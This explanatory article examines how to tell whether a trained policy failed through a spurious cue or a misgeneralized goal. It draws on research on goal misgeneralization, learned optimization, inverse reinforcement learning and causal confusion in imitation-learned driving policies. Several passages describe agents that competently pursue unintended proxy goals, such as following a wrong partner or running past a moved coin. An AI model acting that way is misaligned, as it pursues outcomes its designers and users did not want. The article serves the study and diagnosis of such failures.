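# Spurious Cue or Wrong Goal? Diagnosing a Policy's Failure When a Training Correlation Breaks

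## Two ways to read the same failure

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A driving policy maps camera images to steering and braking, and a game-playing policy maps screen pixels to button presses. Engineers seldom write these rules by hand. They usually use a learning algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network scores well in training. They then deploy the network in situations that differ from the ones it trained on.

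Some policies fail because two things that always occurred together in training no longer do. The driving policy in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) learned by imitating a driver, and it brakes only when the brake light on the dashboard is on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a game agent to fetch a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

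Most people would say that the driver relied on a spurious cue and that the game agent pursued the wrong goal. A spurious cue is a feature that predicted the right action in training but does not make that action right. One could also swap the descriptions. Perhaps the driver has the "goal" of matching its braking to a light, and perhaps the game agent just presses the right-hand button whatever is on the screen. The choice matters because each description implies something about how the policy would behave in untested situations. A policy that follows a cue responds to it in a fixed way, whatever the result, whereas a policy with a goal adjusts its actions to bring about an outcome and so should find another route if someone blocks its usual one.

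### Learning from demonstrations and from reward

The driver learned by behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. The recordings pair what the expert could see at each moment with what the expert did. The algorithm fits the policy to these pairs much like fitting an image classifier to labelled photographs, but the pairs don't show which part of the view the expert was responding to.

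The game agent was trained with reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, a reward function scores the results, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring actions more likely. Such a policy can try different actions, but only in the environments its designers built for training.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it now encounters. Often the shift comes from a change in the environment, such as a moved coin or different weather. But a policy can also cause one through its own actions. De Haan and colleagues point out that the expert's actions determined which situations were recorded, while the cloned policy's actions determine which situations it encounters on the road. These situations can differ even if the road doesn't change.

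Developers usually test a policy on a random part of their data that they held out of training. This does not catch the problem, because the held-out data contains the same coincidences as the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons only in the other two. Sorting the pictures by shape, by position, or by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would pass a held-out test. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes elsewhere.

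### Equal scores, different rules

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain the general point in terms of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does. Training searches a family of functions *f*<sub>θ</sub>, one for each setting θ of the parameters, for one that scores well on the training data. Suppose two settings, θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>, both score well there but behave differently on data the system meets later. The training score doesn't distinguish between them, so which one training finds depends on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a particular architecture and algorithm to favor some solutions over others.

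Their smallest example has no neural network, which makes it easy to check. An assistant learns to book flights for a user called Alice by watching her choose. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of three features (cost, number of stops, and whether it flies at night) and books the one with the highest score. Alice's real weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three features, stops most of all. The assistant happens to learn (1, −5, 2), the weights of someone who likes paying more and flying at night. Here is how the two sets of weights score one of the choices it learned from.

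| Flight | Alice's weights (−1, −5, −3) | Learned weights (1, −5, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost 7, no stops, night (her choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both settings rank Alice's chosen flight first. They also predict her other training choice, because there too she took a nonstop flight over flights with one stop. The heavy penalty on stops determines the top flight in both examples, so they don't show whether the other two weights are positive or negative. Given a new list where cost and night flying determine the ranking, the assistant books the flight Alice would like least.

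The same problem occurs in large systems. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They trained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found that models differing only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed could perform equally well on held-out data but differently on tests of other situations.

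They distinguish this from cases where the training data favour the wrong feature. In one such case, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctor's judgement, which may have used information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. One would expect every well-trained model to share a defect like that. But a failure common to all seeds does not show that the data favour the cue, because a strong inductive bias can also produce uniform failure. Langosco and colleagues saw the same failure across several seeds, although the coin and the end of the level predicted reward equally well in their training levels.

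Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into a small theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) if both make exactly the same policies optimal in every training situation. If the two functions diverge badly in some other situation, a training method that could return any policy optimal in training may return one that optimises the wrong function there. The theorem does not give the probability of this happening. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their framework leaves open which of the two rules training will produce.

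### What counts as pursuing the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe a learned program that competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in the new situation. They also require the training feedback to have been correct. If the reward itself favoured the bad behaviour, the problem is a different one, usually called specification gaming. The intended goal is the outcome that the designers wanted and the training signal rewarded. A proxy goal is the outcome that occurred alongside it in training and that the policy now seems to pursue.

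In a capability failure, by contrast, the policy stops acting competently. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, in a world with obstacles, alongside a partner that knew the order. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left the view alone and swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the partner, steering around obstacles as skilfully as before and collecting penalties. It could observe those penalties, so it had the information it needed to notice the error. An agent that did nothing would have scored about zero, far better than this one did.

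*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that the distinction matters in practice because competence can make things worse. The paper considers a policy that plans with one learned model of how the world responds and another of what is desirable. Improving the policy's model of the world should reduce capability failures. But if its model of what is desirable is skewed, the same improvement helps it plan more effectively toward the wrong goal.

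Shah and colleagues held their own examples to three requirements:

1. The policy behaves well in training and badly in the new situation, with no further training in between.
2. It has clear abilities that it visibly retains in the new situation.
3. An observer can attribute a goal to it there, in the sense that it performs nearly optimally on some non-trivial task.

The second requirement needs a test of ability, because a policy that never fetches the coin gives no direct evidence that it could. The proposed test is to tune the policy. A policy is capable of a task in a given setting if people can get it to do the task well there quickly, relative to training a new policy from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a language model's instructions or training it further on a small amount of data. For the flight assistant, it means changing the weights. The assistant is capable of picking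 the most expensive flight, since the weights (1, 0, 0) make it do so, but it can't be tuned to pick the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its three features records that.

The formal definition uses this test to check whether the policy is capable of achieving the *intended* goal in the new situation. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the policy has this capability. Otherwise Shah and colleagues call it a capability failure, even if the behaviour looks purposeful. Langosco and colleagues do not require this capability; they ask whether the behaviour fits an agent seeking some reward better than it fits a fixed device. The tuning test is easier to run on a large network, but Shah and colleagues give no threshold for "quickly" and call their definition provisional.

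The third requirement is loose, because Shah and colleagues count as a goal any task that the policy's behaviour can be viewed as solving. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, and the policy need not represent a goal internally or desire to reach it. Without the word "non-trivial", almost anything would count as having a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) remark in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that even a bottle cap arguably has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

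Even with that word, the definition covers cases that most people would not call goal-seeking. One classifier was trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and it then labeled any animal in snow a wolf. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, with "detect snow" as the goal. For Geirhos and colleagues, who discuss the similar case of cows on grass, it is a shortcut. Both descriptions are correct by their own definitions, so meeting the three requirements does not by itself show whether a policy follows a cue rule or has a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that abilities and goals are hard to distinguish in classifiers. They think the distinction is clearer in reinforcement learning, where ability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward.

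Attributing goals to a policy can still help predict its behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in more than 100 ways to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects that training had not prepared them for. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Behaviour after a shift can therefore be quite orderly, but that doesn't establish that the agent has a goal, because a fixed habit of steering toward whatever looks most like a cross would also be orderly.

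### Where the two vocabularies came from

Talk of cues and shortcuts developed in supervised learning, where systems label inputs and rarely act. Geirhos and colleagues grouped several older names under "shortcut learning", among them dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. They also drew on animal psychology, including a story of rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. From the same field they took the rule that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its performance well enough. Anyone who follows that rule will first attribute a failure to a cue, and will want evidence before crediting the system with anything more.

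Talk of goals came from writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Hubinger and colleagues worried about networks that might search for ways to achieve an objective, and noted that such a system's abilities might carry over to new situations while its objective did not. They gave the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, then encounters blue doors and red objects that are not doors. A companion note, Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019), proposed measuring the robustness of abilities and objectives on separate axes, since a system that stays capable while pursuing the wrong objective may be worse than one that breaks. Mikulik acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure either.

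Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, named the two axes "capability robustness" and "objective robustness". A summary written for the Alignment Newsletter and posted under Hubinger's piece questioned this division, predicting that performance would rise smoothly with more data and computing power, leaving no clear line between the two. An early version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues used the term "objective robustness failure". They later switched to "goal misgeneralization", a term from Shah and colleagues, partly to avoid having two names for one phenomenon. During these changes, the assumption of an inner search disappeared, and with it much of what had distinguished a wrong goal from a bad cue.

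People who build robots by imitation have mostly kept the older terminology. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) treats causal confusion, a cloned policy's reliance on something that accompanied the expert's action without causing it, as a hazard the field has yet to solve. The name a failure receives therefore depends a good deal on who finds it. Whatever the failure is called, someone diagnosing it needs to know whether the policy will work toward an outcome or repeat a response when the cue and the supposed goal call for different actions.

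## Listing the explanations that fit the failure

A test can only separate explanations that somebody has thought to compare, so a diagnosis should start with a list of every explanation that fits the failure. When a training correlation breaks, there are usually four:

1. The policy follows a cue rule, a fixed response to some feature.
2. The policy has the wrong goal, a proxy for the intended one.
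3. The policy has the right goal but a wrong belief about where or how to achieve it.
4. The policy has lost an ability. In the new situation it can't see, move or plan well enough to do the task.

When people list explanations for a failure, they often leave out the possibility that the policy had a false belief. A "belief" here means information about the world that the policy's choices depend on, whether or not anyone can find it stored inside the network. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example in which an agent walks to a vegetarian cafe but doesn't take the shortest route. The agent may have gone the long way to avoid the temptation of a donut shop. Or it may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that the shop was closed.

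In their statistical model, estimating the agent's preference also requires estimating its belief. If the agent is confident that the noodle shop is open, its route is most probable when it also likes noodles a lot, but if it doesn't think the shop is open, its taste for noodles doesn't affect the route.

A wrong belief differs from a wrong goal in what would correct it. An agent that wants noodles will change course once it learns that the shop is closed, but the news won't affect an agent that never wanted noodles. An agent with a wrong belief also differs from one following a cue rule, because it still plans. If someone closes a street, the mistaken agent should find another way to the shop it wrongly thinks is open.

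### How wrong beliefs drop off the list

The standard definitions of goal misgeneralization do not separate wrong beliefs from wrong goals. A policy with the right goal but a wrong belief about where to find it can pass the tuning test that Shah and colleagues use to rule out a capability failure, and it takes the same path as a policy with the wrong goal. It therefore counts as goal misgeneralization.

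Langosco and colleagues' division between abilities and goals has the same gap. Knowing where the coin currently is doesn't fit well under either heading, since an agent can know exactly how to run and jump and still be wrong about the coin's location. Their introduction describes an agent that might not recognize the coin in a new position and so navigates competently to the wrong place. Read literally, that agent has a perception problem, and its goal may still be to reach the coin, but they present it as an example of goal misgeneralization.

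Sometimes the evidence does count against the explanation that the agent held a wrong belief. One example is the agent that followed a bad partner to coloured spheres in the wrong order. Shah and colleagues say it should have followed the partner at first, noticed the first penalty, and then explored for itself. Following at first was reasonable, given that partners in training were always right, but the agent kept following as the penalties accumulated. Even this isn't conclusive, because an agent that never met an unreliable partner may not have learned to treat a penalty as evidence about partners.

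In one of their hypothetical cases, they remove the doubt by stipulating what the policy knows, which an investigator can't do for a real failure. An assistant learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book a user's social events in restaurants, and it keeps booking restaurants during the pandemic even though it *knows* that the user now prefers video calls.

A modelling assumption can also rule out a wrong belief as an explanation. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts with an observer who infers both an agent's goal *g* and its changing beliefs *b* from its actions. The probability of each action *a* depends on both, P(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *b*<sub>t−1</sub>, *g*). The paper then assumes that the agent has perfect knowledge of its environment, so the true state *s* replaces the belief, giving P(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t−1</sub>, *g*), and the observer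 no longer has any beliefs to infer. This is harmless if the agent really can see everything, but otherwise the observer has to treat every trip to the wrong place as evidence about the agent's goal, or as a random slip.

### A room with a lamp and a charger

A small example shows what each explanation predicts. A robot starts at the left end of the middle row in a room divided into a five-by-five grid. During training, a lamp hangs at the right end of that row, the charger is always under the lamp, and the robot learns to drive straight there. Then someone moves the lamp to the top left corner and leaves the charger in place. The robot drives two squares up to the lamp and does not charge.

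A habit of always driving right would also have worked in training. But it would have taken the robot to the charger here, so it doesn't fit this failure. The following explanations do:

- Cue rule: step toward the lamp whenever it is in sight.
- Wrong goal: be at the lamp.
- Right goal, wrong belief: be on the charger, which is under the lamp.
- Lost ability: the new layout has upset the robot's vision or steering, and it reached the lamp by luck.

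Predicting what the robot will do under each explanation requires some assumptions. A robot following the cue rule has no memory and can't get around obstacles, so it pushes against any wall in its way and stands still when it can't see the lamp. A robot with a goal can drive around a wall and remember where it saw the lamp. The robot can see an uncovered lamp from anywhere but recognises the charger only from two squares away or closer, and it treats what it sees as accurate. If it starts away from the lamp, the run ends when it reaches the lamp.

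| Test | Cue rule | Wrong goal | Right goal, wrong belief | Lost ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Lamp in the top left corner, charger still at the right end of the middle row | Drives to the lamp | Drives to the lamp | Drives to the lamp | No reliable destination |
| 2. The same, with a wall on the square between robot and lamp | Pushes against the wall | Goes around the wall to the lamp | Goes around the wall to the lamp | No reliable destination |
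| 3. Robot starts at the lamp, charger in view two squares away | Stays at the lamp | Stays at the lamp | Drives to the charger | No reliable destination |
| 4. Lamp in the top left corner, behind a screen after the robot has seen it once | Stands still | Drives to where the lamp was | Drives to where the lamp was | No reliable destination |

Moving the lamp away from the charger breaks the training correlation, but it doesn't distinguish between the cue rule, the wrong goal and the wrong belief, because the robot would go to the lamp in all three cases. Even a robot that only wanted to charge would have good reason to look there first, since the charger was under the lamp in every room it trained in. Repeating the test does help check for lost ability, because a robot that was merely confused wouldn't reach the lamp every time.

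An observer needs at least two more results to tell the remaining explanations apart. Testing the policy with the wall or the screen distinguishes the cue rule from the two explanations that involve a goal. Testing it with the charger in view then distinguishes the wrong belief from the wrong goal.

Use of both the wall and the screen is worthwhile because the two tests rely on different assumptions. If the training room never had walls, a robot whose goal is to reach the lamp might not know how to get around a wall, and it would push against it just as a robot following the cue rule would. The screen test requires memory. The game agents that Langosco and colleagues trained were feedforward networks, which compute each action from the current input alone, so they would fail the screen test whatever their goal.

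The opposite mistake is also possible, because a slightly richer cue rule ("keep your last heading, and slide along anything you bump into") could pass both tests. The table therefore rules out only one cue rule, and anyone who proposes another has to work out its predictions.

Putting the charger in view exposes a wrong belief about where the charger is, but the robot might instead be wrong about how charging works. If it believes the lamp does the charging, it will stay at the lamp even with the charger in plain view, just like a robot whose goal is the lamp. To distinguish these cases, one could let the robot charge once at an unlit charger, without any further training, and then repeat the test. A robot that wanted to charge, and can learn from the experience, should now leave the lamp.

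The length of the run also matters. If the first test continues after the robot reaches the lamp, a robot that expected a charger there may start searching. But it may also sit and wait if it is slow to give up that belief, so staying put doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour, is a general version of this problem. Usually, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

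*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity into two kinds. One of them, representational unidentifiability, concerns how one writes the reward down. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which behaviour is best, so four squares worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an agent the same incentives as squares worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also include the constant reward in this kind, since any behaviour is optimal for an agent that gets the same reward everywhere. No experiment can remove representational unidentifiability, but apart from the constant reward it is harmless.

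Experimental unidentifiability is the kind that matters for diagnosis. It occurs when two rewards differ but the agent has not yet been in a situation where they would lead to different behaviour. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps square *y* carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. With walls added, the agent's route in one layout shows that *y* is rewarding, and in another layout the agent goes to *y* instead of *x* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4.

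Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment can recover the reward to any desired precision with few experiments. The method first has the agent choose between the two states in each pair, which halves the candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state the same way. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until it finds that state's value. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

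Langosco and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralization, which can arise when an agent first meets situations that distinguish the possible goals after training. In the lamp room, "reach the lamp" and "reach the charger" had the same best route throughout training. But Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in an environment it knows. Under that assumption, moving the lamp would have been enough to tell the two goals apart, since a robot with the goal of charging would have driven straight to the charger. The charger-in-view test is necessary only because the robot may be mistaken about where the charger is.

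Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour if its beliefs are unknown. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise patients' health. They assume that it has learned exactly how each treatment turns out in its training environment. It must then treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI could be using either of two models of the world that match all the training observations. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has seen all its training behaviour therefore can't tell which treatment it will choose.

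Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. They prove this by choosing the planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

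One would naturally reply that such a planner is a cheat and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward, and show that this doesn't help. Three odd explanations always come out about as simple as the simplest one available. Applied to the robot, they are:

- It has no preferences, and its planner just outputs these moves. This is a cue rule under another name.
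- It gets a reward for making exactly the moves it makes, and greedily takes the best-paying move each time.
- It gets a penalty for making exactly those moves, and always takes the worst-paying move.

These explanations are all short for the same reason. Any program for a planner and reward that fits the behaviour can be run to produce that behaviour, and a few more lines turn the result into one of these explanations. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a robot that wants to charge from one that hates charging but always chooses the worst plan for avoiding it. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help either, since a planner that reproduces its behaviour can do so in all of them.

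"A few more lines" depends on the programming language, and one could invent a contrived language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations of *human* behaviour are considerably more complex than the odd ones, because human biases take so much detail to describe. This may well not hold for a small robot whose behaviour amounts to "take the shortest path to the charger". But even then, the explanations would be nearly tied on simplicity, so simplicity wouldn't help someone choose between them.

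### Assumptions that break the tie, and what they cost

People regularly judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Anyone who diagnoses a policy makes them too. Even someone who compares a cue rule with a goal by calculating probabilities has to specify in advance how an agent with that goal would act.

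The simplest assumption is that the agent acts optimally. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses how wrong an assumption about the agent's behaviour can be before it leads to the wrong reward, and finds that assuming optimality leaves no margin for error. There is more margin in assuming Boltzmann rationality, which means that the agent makes mistakes but makes worse ones less often. An observer who assumes this can still infer a reward with the right optimal behaviour, provided that the agent chooses the best actions most often.

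None of the standard assumptions they examined is robust to an error about what the agent's actions lead to. An observer makes this error if the robot acts as though lamps charge batteries but the observer assumes it knows they don't. The 2022 result requires the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal behaviour, which left open the possibility that small errors do only small damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then found that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of that link will ever be free of error.

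Treating mistakes as random noise can also mislead, because many mistakes are systematic. Evans and colleagues consider an agent that eats at a donut shop twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. A model that allows only random mistakes gives a clear but probably wrong answer, that the agent prefers donuts. Their own model also allows for an agent that gives in to nearby temptations against its earlier plans. Its answer is less certain, giving a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe.

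A weaker assumption is that the agent's actual goal, though unknown, usually agrees with the intended one. Bellot and colleagues apply this to their medical AI by calculating a lower limit on the value the AI places on one treatment minus the value it places on the other. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a lower limit above 0 would rule out the other treatment. When the goal is known, the two lower limits are −0.4 and −0.8. If the observer knows only that the AI counts a healthy patient as healthy at least 90% of the time, the limits fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer assumes no link between the actual and intended goals, both fall to −1, and the training behaviour rules out nothing.

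The alternative is to look at how the agent reaches its decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is better. The two goals are opposites, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same call. One could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, which is the same idea as showing the robot its charger. If she were a program, one could instead read her decision procedure and check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are good or when they are bad. Reading the program works only if its variables mean what their names suggest, as Armstrong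 and Mindermann point out, and the variables in a trained network have no names.

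## Cloned policies that copy a correlate of the expert's action

Causal confusion is the clearest case for blaming a cue, because the experimenter often knows which feature the policy relied on and that the expert ignored it. De Haan and colleagues imagined the driver that brakes only when the dashboard light is on, and compared it with a second policy that has the same architecture and learns from the same recordings, but with the dashboard masked out. Both policies predict the expert's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because it had to learn to brake for pedestrians.

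### Why the light predicts braking

The expert sees a pedestrian and presses the brake pedal, which turns on the light. Braking lasts for many video frames, so the expert is usually still braking in any frame where the light is on. The light therefore predicts the expert's next action even if the expert never looks at it.

A made-up example shows how easily a learning algorithm can adopt such a rule. Suppose the expert brakes exactly when a pedestrian is ahead, a pedestrian appears once every 200 steps and stays for 20, and the light shows whether the brake was on one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" then agrees with the expert on 198 of every 200 steps. It is wrong only when the pedestrian appears and on the first step after the pedestrian has gone. The rule "brake if there is a pedestrian" is always right, but the network has to recognise pedestrians to use it. If the network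 misses them in more than two of the 20 frames, this rule scores worse than the one based on the light.

On the road, the policy's own actions control the light. When a pedestrian appears, the light is off because the policy hasn't braked yet, so the policy doesn't brake and the light stays off.

De Haan and colleagues describe this with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects. The previous observation and the previous action have arrows to everything the driver now sees. For example, a pedestrian who was there a moment ago is probably still there, and pressing the brake turned on the light. Only some of what the driver sees, such as the pedestrian but not the light, has an arrow to the expert's next action. The light and the next action are still correlated because both depend on what happened a moment earlier.

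The graph separates two probabilities. *p*(*A* | *X*) is how often the expert took action *A* in recorded moments when *X* was present. *p*(*A* | do(*X*)) is how often the expert would take action *A* if someone set *X* by hand, cutting the arrows that normally determine it. In the made-up example, the expert brakes on 19 of every 20 steps when the light is on, so *p*(brake | light on) is 0.95. If a mechanic switched the light on at random moments, the expert would brake no more often than usual, so *p*(brake | do(light on)) is 0.10. Behavioural cloning fits the first probability. De Haan and colleagues argue that a robust policy needs the second, since a distribution shift acts like someone setting *X* by hand. They prove under mild assumptions that a learner can match the expert's response to all such interventions only if its graph has the right arrows.

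### More information, worse performance

To test whether this happens in practice, they added the previous action to the inputs of some standard test problems: MountainCar, where a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, they showed the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

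All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Policies without the extra input approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward, so a developer choosing by validation error would have picked the worse policy.

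De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from Wang and colleagues that show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's past positions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out demonstrations, so lower is better.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.834 | 0.989 |
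| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary so much that they would be weak evidence alone, but all three driving measures show the same effect. De Haan and colleagues call the results strong evidence of causal confusion. The results do show that history improved prediction and made driving worse, but they don't identify what in the history the policy was using.

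### Finding the causes by intervention

A standard method for working out from recordings which inputs an expert used can fail. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, where the car's position and speed cause the expert's action and the added previous action does not. The method tests whether each input still gives information about the action once the previous observation and action are known. All three inputs gave less than 0.03 bits each, so by this test the expert used none of them. The test fails because the car's position and speed follow exactly from the previous observation and action, so they add no information.

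Their remedy uses interventions instead. Each of *n* inputs either causes the expert's action or doesn't, which gives 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible graphs. A list *G* of *n* ones and zeros can represent any of them. The algorithm trains one network to act as a policy for every graph:

π<sub>*G*</sub>(*X*) = *f*([*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*])

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero in *G* removes the corresponding input. The network *f* also receives *G*, which indicates which inputs are missing. During training the algorithm draws *G* at random, so the finished network can drive while ignoring either the light or the pedestrian, depending on *G*.

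The algorithm then searches for the right list. If no expert is available, it picks a list, runs the policy that uses those inputs for an episode and records the total reward. After each episode, it fits a linear regression that weights each input by how much including it tends to raise the reward. It then favours lists with high-weight inputs, so it doesn't have to try all 2<sup>*n*</sup> lists. If an expert is available, the algorithm instead finds the situations where the policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there.

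On MountainCar and Hopper, the search identified the true causes, and after tens of episodes of trial runs the reward was close to that of a policy without the extra input. De Haan and colleagues compared the version of their method that queries the expert with DAgger, a standard remedy for distribution shift. In DAgger, the policy acts, the expert gives the right action for the situations it reaches, and the policy trains on the data with those answers added before acting again. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards, far more than their method used.

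For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs then eliminated the printed digit's effect in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, while expert queries didn't help. In Pong, randomizing the inputs that the search had rejected changed the digit but not the ball or paddles.

The method depends on each input standing for one thing. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) later tested the method on simulated robots that saw only their joint positions. With 100 trial runs, the method earned less reward than DAgger did with 100 queries on all four robots where it could run, which the paper attributes to the method's failure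 to separate the inputs. Its advantage over DAgger may therefore hold only for tasks with a few inputs that each stand for one thing.

### Stalled cars and copied actions

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes a more realistic case. Its policies drove in a simulated town using a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn right at the next junction". In the training data, a car that had stopped at a red light almost always stayed stopped at the next step. The policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

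They counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose as the training data grew from 2 hours to 100. They explain that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours mostly repeat those. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) adds that each extra variable a policy observes, such as speed, spreads the training data more thinly over the possible combinations of values.

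Unlike the brake light, speed was something the expert did use. The expert was a program that held 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed to about 15 km/h for turns, so its throttle had to depend on the car's speed. Codevilla and colleagues say that without speed as an input, a policy can't learn when to accelerate or brake to reach the speed it needs. A search that can only keep or remove a whole input would therefore have no good choice here. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the vision part of the network to predict the car's speed from the image, to make the policy depend less on the speedometer. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still stalled.

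Wen and colleagues attribute many of these failures to policies that copy the expert's previous action, which they call the copycat problem. For example, an expert waiting at a red light brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step afterwards. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action gets every step right except the one where the expert starts to move. When the policy drives the car itself, the previous action is its own, so it keeps braking after the light turns green.

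They expect a policy to copy the previous action when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the last action from what it sees. Two successive camera frames are often enough for that. To test for copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the expert's runs and once on the cloned policy's. The clone's actions were easier to predict on all six simulated robots. On Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Clones that were more predictable relative to the expert tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. One two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some cloned policies for HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

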